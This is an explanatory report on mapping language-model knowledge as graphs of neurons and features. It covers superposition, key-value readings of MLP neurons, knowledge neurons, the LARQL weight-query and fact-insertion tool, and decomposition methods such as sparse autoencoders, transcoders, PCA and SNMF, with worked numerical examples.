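# Knowledge graphs built from the features and neurons of language models

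## What a graph of a model's internal units is

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model will usually produce "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but it doesn't store that fact as readable text. Its knowledge is encoded in billions of numerical weights, set by training rather than by programmers. Some researchers try to make this knowledge visible as a graph, in which the nodes are units inside the model and the links are computed from the model's activity or its weights.

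### Facts as triples, units as nodes

The name "knowledge graph" comes from an older kind of database. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the definition is still disputed and adopt an inclusive one, in which a knowledge graph is a body of data about the real world whose nodes stand for entities and whose edges stand for relations between them. In Wikidata, a well-known public example, the basic entry is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France), which can be drawn as an arrow from Paris to France labelled "capital of". *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) follows the convention that a triple's presence means the fact is true. A person can therefore read each arrow as a sentence and check it against the world.

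A graph of internal units offers much less information than an ordinary knowledge graph. A node is a unit such as neuron 4,112 of layer 20. If it has a name, such as "Paris" or "French cities", that name is a guess made by a person or another model after looking at text on which the unit is active. A link is a number, such as 0.31, with no relation attached. A strong link between a "Paris" unit and a "France" unit is equally consistent with "capital of" and "located in". It may also only reflect that the two words often appear in the same sentences.

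A graph of a model's internal units is accurate if it matches the model, even where the model is wrong about the world. If a model had wrongly learned that Lyon is the capital of France, an accurate graph of it would contain that error. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built a labelled graph of this kind from a biology textbook. They distinguish it from Freebase and Wikidata because its nodes are units of the model rather than named things in the world. They also hold that weighted links alone do not make a knowledge graph, and they add relation phrases in a separate step.

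### Inside a transformer block

The language models in this report are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, while the MLP layer works on each token's vector separately. A final step converts the last token's vector into scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

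Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that after block $l$ the vector at a given token is

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}.$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers exchange information. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream when it takes dot products with the vector and "writes to" the stream when it adds something to the vector.

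An MLP layer expands its input into hidden units, called neurons, and projects the result back to the residual stream. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In the older design, each neuron has one input vector. The neuron takes the dot product of that vector with the residual stream, then applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced gated neurons to the transformer. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), one variant, SwiGLU, was later used in major model families including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen.

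A gated neuron has two reading vectors and one writing vector. Let $x$ be the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step. Neuron $i$ computes

$$g_i = w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_{\text{up}}^{(i)} \cdot x, \qquad a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i,$$

and then adds $a_i\, w_{\text{down}}^{(i)}$ to the stream. In SwiGLU, $\sigma$ is the Swish function, $z/(1+e^{-z})$. It stays close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is very negative, with a shallow dip below zero in between. Take $g_i = 3$ and $u_i = 2$: the activation $a_i$ is about 5.7. Change $u_i$ to −2 and it becomes −5.7. Keep $u_i = 2$ but change $g_i$ to −3, and it shrinks to about −0.3. The gate mostly decides whether the neuron acts at all, and the other reading vector decides how strongly and with which sign.

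Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate this with a neuron whose gate vector detects that a verb should come next and whose second reading vector detects the candidate word "review". The neuron responds strongly to evidence for or against "review" only where a verb is likely. They also note that the same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. A graph may therefore need two nodes for one gated neuron, one per sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count neurons this way.

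A single neuron in an MLP layer may represent a concept because the layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the layer's activations would therefore change the model's behavior, even if the matrices connected to them were rotated to match. The residual stream can be rotated this way without changing the model's behavior, so none of its coordinates is special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes like the MLP neurons a privileged basis. Such a basis makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

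### From neurons to features

Individual neurons often don't correspond to single concepts. Early work on neural networks drew on the neuron doctrine from neuroscience, the view that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how this approach was complicated by polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If that neuron were a node in a graph, it would link to both Korean vocabulary and web protocols, and anyone following those links would see a connection between the two that the model may never make.

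The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, since a concept that is present also registers faintly on the directions of others. This interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping concepts then rarely occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) observes that once concepts outnumber neurons, the pigeonhole principle means they cannot each have their own neuron, so neurons have to respond to mixtures of concepts.

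In their 2022 toy models, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five artificial concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network put the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a concept that is fully on produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. The reading on the two far corners is about −0.81, which the ReLU removes.

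It is less certain how much of this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which found the theory useful in practice, still describes it as not well tested. Polysemantic neurons also don't prove superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses. Concepts can have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neuron axes. Every neuron then responds to several concepts, even though the model has enough dimensions to represent them all separately. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) distinguishes this case from superposition.

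Training can also favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token with certainty for A and guesses among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

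If concepts lie along directions that mix many neurons, a direction makes a better node than a neuron. Researchers therefore began to decompose activations into features, which are directions or learned units each meant to represent one concept. What counts as one concept is still loosely defined. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and leaned towards a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the field gave up on neurons too readily, as do Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

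### What a link asserts

Graphs of neurons and graphs of features use the same three kinds of link.

- A co-activation edge asserts that two units are active on the same text more often than chance would predict.
- A weight edge asserts that what one unit writes lines up with what another reads, so that activity in the first would tend to raise or lower the second.
- An attribution edge asserts that, on one particular prompt, one unit contributed an estimated amount to the activation of another.

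Travel articles alone could give the "Paris" and "France" units a strong co-activation edge, even if neither affected the other. A weight edge is computed without any text. Because every layer adds to the same stream, multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a much later one gives the strength of the direct connection between them. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call these products virtual weights. If the receiving neuron is gated, it has two reading vectors, so the product gives two numbers. But a connection in the weights may go unused on every prompt people type. An attribution edge measures use on a particular prompt, and it may vanish when someone rewords the question.

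Researchers test what a unit does by interfering with it. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that they can record every neuron in a network at once, and can silence or stimulate any of them. Silencing a unit is called ablation. The researcher sets the unit's activation to zero, or to its average over some body of text, then runs the rest of the model and looks at how the output changes. Using zero is simpler, but Arora and colleagues warn that it may push activations outside their normal range. Using the average partly avoids this problem while still removing any information the unit carried about the particular prompt.

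In steering, the researcher instead forces a unit's activation up or down, or adds its direction to the residual stream, and checks whether the output changes as expected from the unit's label. Both tests can mislead. Ablating a unit may change nothing because other units carry the same information, and steering it far beyond its natural range may produce effects that its ordinary activity never has.

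### Represented, stored, used

A viewer who sees an arrow from a "Paris" node to a "France" node may draw several conclusions at once, and it helps to consider each separately.

The weakest claim is that the model represents the concept, meaning that some unit or direction inside it varies reliably with whether the text concerns Paris. Activity recorded over varied text can support this claim, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model uses that unit or direction. Sharkey and colleagues raise the same problem for probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to pick out a concept from activations. They point out that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

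A different claim is that the fact is stored here, meaning that the weights at this spot supply the step from Paris to France. Activity can't establish this, because a unit in layer 20 may fire for France when an earlier layer has made the association and written the result into the residual stream, or when the prompt itself mentioned France. Weight edges are better evidence, since a stored association must be in the weights, but a match between two vectors may reflect general relatedness instead of the relation "capital of".

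Another claim is that the model uses the unit when it answers. Bricken and colleagues list showing that a network has learned a property of its data and showing that it is using that property on a specific example as separate aims. Attribution edges estimate use, and ablation and steering test the estimate.

The associations a model uses to answer a prompt can differ from those stored in its weights. If a model is given a story in which Lyon is the capital of France and then asked for the capital, it may well answer "Lyon". Its "France" units may take part in producing that answer, but the association came from the prompt. A model might also have "Paris, capital of, France" stored in its weights and still answer a given prompt by a cruder route, such as naming the country's most famous city. Both routes lead to the correct answer for France, and only a question like the capital of Australia,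 where the cruder route leads to Sydney, would expose the difference.

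## Reading neurons one at a time

A graph of neurons is readable only if each neuron has a name. Researchers name a neuron based on its weights, the text that activates it, or how changing its activation affects the model's answers.

### Neurons as keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares an MLP layer with a neural memory, an older network component that holds pairs of vectors called keys and values. A neural memory compares its input with every key, then returns a mixture of the values in which the best-matching keys count most. An ungated MLP layer with $n$ neurons does almost the same thing:

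$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Here $k_i$ is the neuron's input vector, $v_i$ is its output vector and $f$ is the nonlinear function. The only difference is that a neural memory uses softmax, which makes the coefficients $m_i$ add up to one, so a stronger match for one key lowers the coefficients of the others. An MLP layer has no such constraint, and any number of its neurons can be strongly active at once. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the formula with its bias terms, one of which is a fixed vector that the layer adds at every token. That vector belongs to no neuron, so a graph of neurons leaves it out.

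The formula is just algebra, so it holds for any MLP layer of this kind, even an untrained one with random weights. The claim about knowledge is a separate conjecture that each key captures one or more patterns in the input text, and that the matching value represents the tokens likely to come next. For example, one neuron's key might match sentences that are about to name a French city, and its value might favour "Paris" and "Lyon".

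Researchers can read neuron $i$'s value vector $v_i$ as words through vocabulary projection, which multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix that the model uses to produce its logits. This matrix has one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The neuron's score for token $t$ is $u_t \cdot v_i$, and sorting the scores gives a list of the tokens that the neuron promotes.

Suppose a neuron's scores are 4 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and −1 for "banana". With an activation of 1.5, it adds 6, 3 and −1.5 to the three logits. This raises the logit of "Paris" by 3 more than that of "Lyon", which multiplies the odds of "Paris" over "Lyon" by $e^3$, or about 20. If the neuron is gated and its activation is −1.5, it divides those odds by the same factor. A label based on the highest-scoring tokens is therefore right for only one sign of a gated neuron's activation.

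In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied this reading to the whole prediction process. They treated the vector at each token as a probability distribution over the vocabulary that changes from layer to layer. Each MLP layer adds an update to this vector, which can be split into smaller updates, each from a single value vector. They found that these smaller updates often promote concepts a person can recognise. They also used their findings to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost 50%. This is some evidence that the lists partly describe what the vectors do, although an intervention can lower toxicity without every list being right.

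The developer Chris Hay used his tool LARQL to index the weights of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. In his index, the word "France" matches a neuron in layer 27 whose output vector points to "Paris". The neuron looks like a stored fact, with "France" as the key and "Paris" as the value.

### Descriptions from activating text

A neuron's weights don't show when it fires in practice. To find out, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token and collect the passages where it was highest. A person then looks for what the passages have in common. This takes too long for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers have used other language models to do it.

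In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) labelled neurons automatically in three steps. First, a model reads the passages that most activate a neuron, with the activation marked at each token, and writes a short description. Next, a model receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activations on other text. Finally, the description gets a score for how closely the predicted activations match the real ones. If the description is "French cities" but the neuron also fires on perfume brands, the predictions miss those activations and the score drops. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained smaller open models to write the descriptions, which makes labelling a whole model cheaper.

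Top passages can be misleading because they show only the extreme of a neuron's range. The polysemantic neuron from the previous section might have only Korean text in its top 20 passages, and a reader would call it a Korean neuron. Including passages with moderate activation makes this mistake less likely. For a gated neuron, the reader also needs passages from the negative extreme, which may be unrelated to the top passages.

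These descriptions also differ from vocabulary projection because the passages show what activates a neuron, while the projection shows what it promotes. The two needn't match. A neuron that fires on the words "capital of", for example, may promote the names of cities. Drawing an arrow through a neuron requires both readings, because the arrow runs from what activates the neuron to what the neuron promotes.

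### Knowledge neurons

Neither reading shows that the model uses the neuron to answer a question. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) instead uses a fill-in-the-blank prompt for a known fact, such as "The capital of France is ___", and scores every neuron by how much it contributes to the probability of the right word.

The scores come from integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a network's output among its parts. Let $\bar a_i$ be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let $P(a)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the researcher sets the activation to $a$. Then

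$$\text{score}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar a_i)\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced values of $\alpha$. An ordinary gradient measures only the slope at the neuron's normal activation, so it can miss the neuron's effect. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.2 with the neuron at zero, rises to 0.9 when the neuron reaches half its normal activation, and then stays flat. The slope at the normal activation is zero, but the integral adds up the slopes along the whole path and gives 0.7, the total increase in probability.

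Scoring neurons on a single prompt also picks out those that respond to its wording or grammar, so the method repeats the scoring on several phrasings of the same fact and keeps the neurons that score highly across them. Suppressing these knowledge neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The neurons also tended to fire on ordinary text that expressed the same fact. Two preliminary case studies tried to use these neurons to update or erase facts.

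The suppression result is weaker evidence than the amplification result or the activity on ordinary text, because it alone follows from how the method selects neurons. When only one neuron varies, the integral above equals $P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is exactly the drop in the answer's probability when a researcher sets the neuron to zero, so suppressing a high-scoring neuron must lower that probability on the same prompt.

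*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) also tested whether suppressing neurons damages other facts, using models that take both images and text. It measured how much of the target knowledge was removed and how much other knowledge survived. The paper's new method suppressed the target best, which the paper attributes to selecting neurons by differences in activation. An earlier method preserved the most other knowledge but did less to remove the target. Suppressing neurons that do nothing would leave all other knowledge intact, so a high survival score means little unless the target knowledge also disappears.

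*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that the idea behind this work, that models recall facts from their MLP weights as if from a key-value memory, is an oversimplification at best. The same editing methods that change a model's facts can also change its grammar, such as whether it matches "these" with a plural noun, and few people would call that knowing a fact about the world. The paper accepts that MLP weights may hold complex patterns that people can interpret, but argues that those patterns do not amount to knowledge. It urges researchers to study attention and the arrangement of layers too.

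A defender of knowledge neurons could answer that the model also learns grammar and keeps it in its weights, so finding facts and grammar in the same place is no surprise. This reply defends the claim that MLP weights hold learned associations, but not the stronger claim that a knowledge neuron holds a fact, because the editing results look the same whether the neuron holds a fact or a habit of word choice. The original paper's stated limits also give reason to doubt the stronger claim. It tested only fill-in-the-blank prompts, left the interactions between knowledge neurons largely unexplored, and left open whether a model can use its stored knowledge more generally, for instance in reasoning.

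### LARQL: a model's weights as a database

If both ends of a neuron can be read as words, someone can search the weights for a fact without running the model. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2024) studied a version of this in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?* They looked for weights related to a topic by comparing them with the topic's embedding, the vector that represents a token before the model's first layer. Their test cases were financial concepts and toxic text detection.

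Hay's LARQL goes further and presents the weights as a graph database that accepts typed queries. It first copies the weights into a set of files called a vindex, short for vector index. The project's README lists 348,200 "features" for Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers. Each is a single neuron, one row of the gate matrix, rather than a feature in the previous section's sense, since no decomposition produced it. The count is consistent with this. *LLMs Are Databases* (2026), a written summary of a video that Hay released in April 2026, gives 10,240 per layer, and 34 times 10,240 is 348,160, which rounds to the README's figure.

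The neurons in LARQL are also links, where the graphs described so far use neurons as nodes. Its nodes are words such as "France" and "Paris", and each neuron is a possible arrow from one to the other. *Mechanistic interpretability*, a page of personal notes on the tool, goes through the query for "France" step by step:

1. LARQL looks up the embedding of the token "France", a list of 2,560 numbers.
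2. In each layer from 14 to 27, it takes the dot product of that embedding with every neuron's gate vector and keeps the ten highest.
3. For each neuron it has kept, it looks up the token that the neuron's output vector promotes most. LARQL computed these tokens in advance by vocabulary projection.
4. It looks up a relation label for the neuron in a separate file, if there is one.
5. It merges results that point to the same word and prints them as a list.

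The README's output for France has four arrows that look like the triples of an ordinary knowledge graph: capital to Paris, language to French, continent to Europe and borders to Spain. The relation names come from files of labels that LARQL attaches to neurons, not from the dot products. Some labels come from clusters of similar relations, and Hay describes others as confirmed by a probe. According to the video summary, 1,785 neurons have confirmed labels, including 76 for "manufacturer" and 46 for "language". That is about 0.5% of the total. For the other neurons, the weights give at most a pair of related words.

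The query also uses only part of each neuron. LARQL's browsing files contain the gate vectors but not the second reading vectors, which determine the sign of a gated neuron's activation. A neuron the tool lists as "France → Paris" could therefore lower the probability of "Paris" when the text is about France. Checking this requires running the model and recording the sign of the activation.

LARQL can add facts as well as list them. Hay's demonstration adds Poseidon as the capital of Atlantis. According to the video summary, LARQL runs a standard prompt for the new fact and records the residual stream at layer 26. It builds a gate vector in the direction of that recording, so that similar prompts activate the neuron, and an output vector that points towards "Poseidon". It installs the pair in a free slot, and a balancing step makes it strong enough for the model to give the new answer without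 changing its answers about other capitals. The personal notes describe a different procedure, which spreads the fact over eight layers and builds the gate vectors from embeddings. The README partly supports both accounts, since one example reports a single neuron at layer 26 and another mentions an insertion across several layers. LARQL can then write the change into the weights and export an ordinary model file.

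The results also vary between accounts. The video summary gives 99.98% confidence in the new answer, with Paris still at 81% for the capital of France. In the README's test on exported weights, the first piece of "Poseidon" gets 56.91% and Paris gets 67.34%. The README describes Paris as preserved, and it is still the top answer, but the same document gives Paris 97.91% without the Atlantis edit. If the two set-ups are comparable, the edit lowered the model's confidence in Paris by about 30 percentage points.

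No independent test of LARQL's graph appears to exist as of October 2026. The README reports that the tool's calculations agree with standard implementations of four models to within 0.01% on a measure of prediction quality. This is good evidence that LARQL runs those models correctly, but it doesn't test whether the arrows or their labels are right. Hay also claims that a language model is literally a graph database, whose matrices are an inefficient way of storing the graph. But the key-value formula splits an MLP layer exactly into separate neurons even when the weights are random, so LARQL could also list arrows for an untrained model, where they would be meaningless. LARQL's insertions show that a person can write an association into MLP weights and have the model use it, but not that training stored the model's existing facts the same way, with one arrow per neuron.

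### Where single-neuron readings fail

Polysemantic neurons are a problem for this kind of graph even when their meanings are related. The video summary describes neuron 9348 in layer 26, which fires for Australia, Italy, Germany and Spain. Hay calls it a "Western nations" neuron, but "countries" or "places with a well-known football team" would fit the four examples just as well. Whichever label is right, the neuron can't store Italy's capital on its own, because if its output vector promoted "Rome" for Italy, it would do so for Germany too.

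Vocabulary projection is less reliable in early layers because training fits the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after the last layer. A neuron in layer 3 writes a vector that dozens of later layers can read and transform, and the neuron's function may be to activate other neurons in layer 10. Its list of promoted tokens can look like noise even if the neuron does something specific. The list can also look sensible by chance, since projecting any vector ranks some tokens highest. LARQL's query for France skips the first 14 layers, which avoids many unreadable outputs but also omits whatever those layers contribute to the fact.

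A fact may also depend on many weak contributions. Hay concedes that "One feature can't tell you what the capital of France is." Suppose 50 neurons each add 0.2 to the logit for "Paris". Together they add 10, enough to determine the answer. But none of them might rank among the ten best matches in its layer, and suppressing any one would barely change the output. A search for the strongest neuron would then miss the fact or, worse, attribute it entirely to a stronger neuron that plays only a minor role.

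The most serious omission is attention. LARQL's query compares gate vectors with the bare embedding of "France", but by layer 14 the vector at that token also includes information that attention has brought in from other tokens. The neurons that fire in a real sentence may therefore differ from those that match the word alone. According to the personal notes, another LARQL command scans the neurons for a whole prompt using only the embedding of its last token. This scan would return the same neurons for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", because both end in "is".

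LARQL can also run the full model and trace how an answer develops. For "The capital of France is", the README gives the rank and probability of "Paris" after each layer, along with what attention and the MLP layer each added to its score at that point:

| Layer | Rank of "Paris" | Probability | Added by attention | Added by MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 50 | 0.002 | +22.2 | +34.4 |
| 23 | 10 | 0.024 | −16.9 | +55.9 |
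| 24 | 1 | 0.714 | +105.7 | +24.4 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.997 | +4.3 | +94.4 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.999 | +83.1 | +18.7 |

"Paris" moves into first place at layer 24, where attention adds more than four times as much as the MLP layer. Over the five layers, attention adds 198.4 and the MLP layers add 227.8, so attention contributes nearly half of the total on this prompt. The answer could still be stored in MLP neurons. Earlier neurons may have retrieved "Paris" at the token "France", and attention may then have carried it to the end of the sentence. In that case, a list of the neurons active at the last token would miss the ones that retrieved it.

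The trace also weakens the example that looked most like a stored fact. LARQL's graph attributes the arrow from France to Paris to a neuron in layer 27. On this prompt, "Paris" already had a probability of 0.999 by the end of layer 26, so that neuron could at most have strengthened the answer.

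## Sparse and dense ways of decomposing activations into features

To find directions that mix several neurons, researchers record a model's activation vector at each token of a text corpus, then look for a set of directions whose weighted sums reproduce those vectors. The methods differ mainly in how many directions they allow and what constraints they place on the weights.

### Two neurons, three concepts

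Suppose a layer has two neurons that represent three concepts. The first concept points along (1, 0), so it activates only neuron 1. The second points along (0, 1), so it activates only neuron 2. The third points along (0.71, 0.71), a direction of length 1 that activates both neurons equally. When the third concept is present at strength 2, the activations are (1.41, 1.41).

Someone who reads the neurons one at a time will conclude that two things are present, each at strength 1.41, for a total of 2.83. With a dictionary containing all three directions, the same activations can be described as one thing present at strength 2. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but a sparse method selects the second because it uses fewer directions and has a smaller total.

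This preference is justified only if concepts are rare enough that two seldom occur together. If the first two concepts really did occur together at strength 1.41, the activations would be identical and the sparse method would wrongly report the third. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also states that, without further assumptions, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate two concepts that always appear together.

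### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in activation vectors and learns to rebuild each one from a few features. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, uses the standard form. For an activation vector $x$, feature $i$ has an encoder direction $e_i$, a decoder direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

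The $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises total activity, with $\lambda$ controlling the trade-off between them. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction.

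The toy example shows why the encoder and decoder need separate directions. If the encoder used the same three directions as the decoder, the input (1.41, 1.41) would give dot products of 1.41, 1.41 and 2. ReLU would keep all three, and the reconstruction would be twice as large as the input. But if the first feature's encoder direction is (1, −1) instead, the feature still responds fully to the first concept and gives zero for the third.

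The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. When only the third feature is active, with a true strength of 2, the SAE minimises $(2 - f)^2 + \lambda f$. The minimum is at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$, so for $\lambda = 0.4$ the estimated strength is 1.8.

Two popular variants avoid this shrinkage by changing the nonlinear step. TopK, which *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies to models that control robots, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, even the copied encoder works on the toy example, because TopK keeps the 2 and drops both 1.41s. However, someone has to choose $k$, and a plain TopK SAE uses the same $k$ for every token, regardless of the text's complexity. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its behaviour as almost on-off. A threshold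 of 1.5 would also separate the 2 from the 1.41s. But if the first concept appeared at strength 3, the third feature's dot product would be 2.12, and that feature would fire by mistake unless training had found a better encoder direction.

A sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the activation vector has dimensions. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, trained on the residual stream halfway through the model, had about 34 million features, but fewer than 300 were active on an average token. This sparsity gives someone building a graph a short list of candidate nodes instead of a long list of unlabelled numbers.

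### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a vector contains at one place in the model, but not how an MLP layer turned its input into its output. A transcoder fills this gap. It takes in the vector that the MLP layer reads, and it learns to predict what the layer will write. The formula for $f_i$ stays the same, and the loss becomes

$$\Big\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - c - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

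Each transcoder feature, like an ungated neuron, has one reading vector and one writing vector. A transcoder is in effect a wider MLP layer in which very few units fire at once. Transcoders are convenient for graphs because a link can run through a feature from the layer's input to its output.

A cross-layer transcoder also lets a feature write to later layers. The predicted output of layer $l$ then sums contributions from features in that layer and every earlier one:

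$$\hat{y}^{(l)} = c^{(l)} + \sum_{l' \le l} \sum_i f_i^{(l')}\, d_i^{(l' \to l)}.$$

If ten consecutive MLP layers all write the same concept, ten separate transcoders may produce ten nodes for it, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates how such features might process a sentence about Michael Jordan, with one feature detecting the name, another detecting sport, and the two together activating a feature for talk about basketball.

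The drawback of a transcoder is that it replaces the layer and can match the layer's output on familiar text by a different calculation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder's functions differ in form from the original network's, which makes it hard to trace a feature back to the weights responsible for it or to predict what happens on unfamiliar text.

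### Principal components, independent components and singular vectors

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes in the same activation vectors as an SAE. It subtracts their average, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. This produces a ranked list of directions, called components, with at most as many components as the vectors have dimensions. Every token gets a positive or negative score on every component, and few scores are exactly zero. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) treats PCA as a general factorization constrained to have perpendicular components, and k-means clustering as the same factorization constrained to use exactly one component per input.

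Principal component analysis gives two perpendicular directions in the toy example, and no such pair can match all three concepts. Suppose each concept appears alone, at strength 2, a third of the time. The first component then points along (0.71, −0.71) and accounts for about 95% of the variance. The first concept scores 1.41 on it, the second −1.41 and the third zero. A graph with this component as a node would wrongly show the first two concepts as opposites and leave out the third. The second component points along the third concept, which scores 0.39 on it, but the other two concepts also score −0.20 each.

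Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one score reveals nothing about the others. The directions need not be perpendicular. ICA often searches for scores whose distribution is far from a bell curve, because mixtures of independent signals tend to look more bell-shaped than the signals themselves. This search suits sparse concepts, whose scores are usually zero with occasional spikes. However, standard ICA returns at most one component per dimension, so two neurons yield at most two components.

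Singular value decomposition (SVD) can produce directions from weights without any text. It writes a weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. Each term reads the input along $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$ and writes it along $u_i$. This resembles the reading and writing vectors of a neuron, and Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, cite early studies that found interpretable directions this way, though they consider the method limited. Apart from the perpendicularity, SVD ranks directions by how strongly the matrix would amplify them. A direction can rank first even if no ordinary text ever produces an input along it.

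### Features as groups of neurons

PCA allows negative scores, so components can cancel each other, and a reader can't treat them as parts that are simply present or absent. Non-negative matrix factorization rules this out by requiring every number to be zero or more. MLP activations can be negative, as the gated neurons earlier showed, so researchers use a looser version, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF). Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, collected the activations of an MLP layer's $d$ neurons on $n$ tokens into a matrix $A$ and approximated it as

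$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a feature, which is a weighted group of neurons. Each entry of $Y$ is the amount of one feature at one token. The algorithm starts from random values and alternates between improving $Z$ and improving $Y$. At every step it keeps only the 1% of neurons with the largest weights in each feature, or 5% for the small model GPT-2. SNMF is therefore sparse in a different sense from an SAE, because each feature uses few neurons but a token can have any number of features. Multiplying a column of $Z$ by the layer's output weights gives the direction that the group writes to the residual stream.

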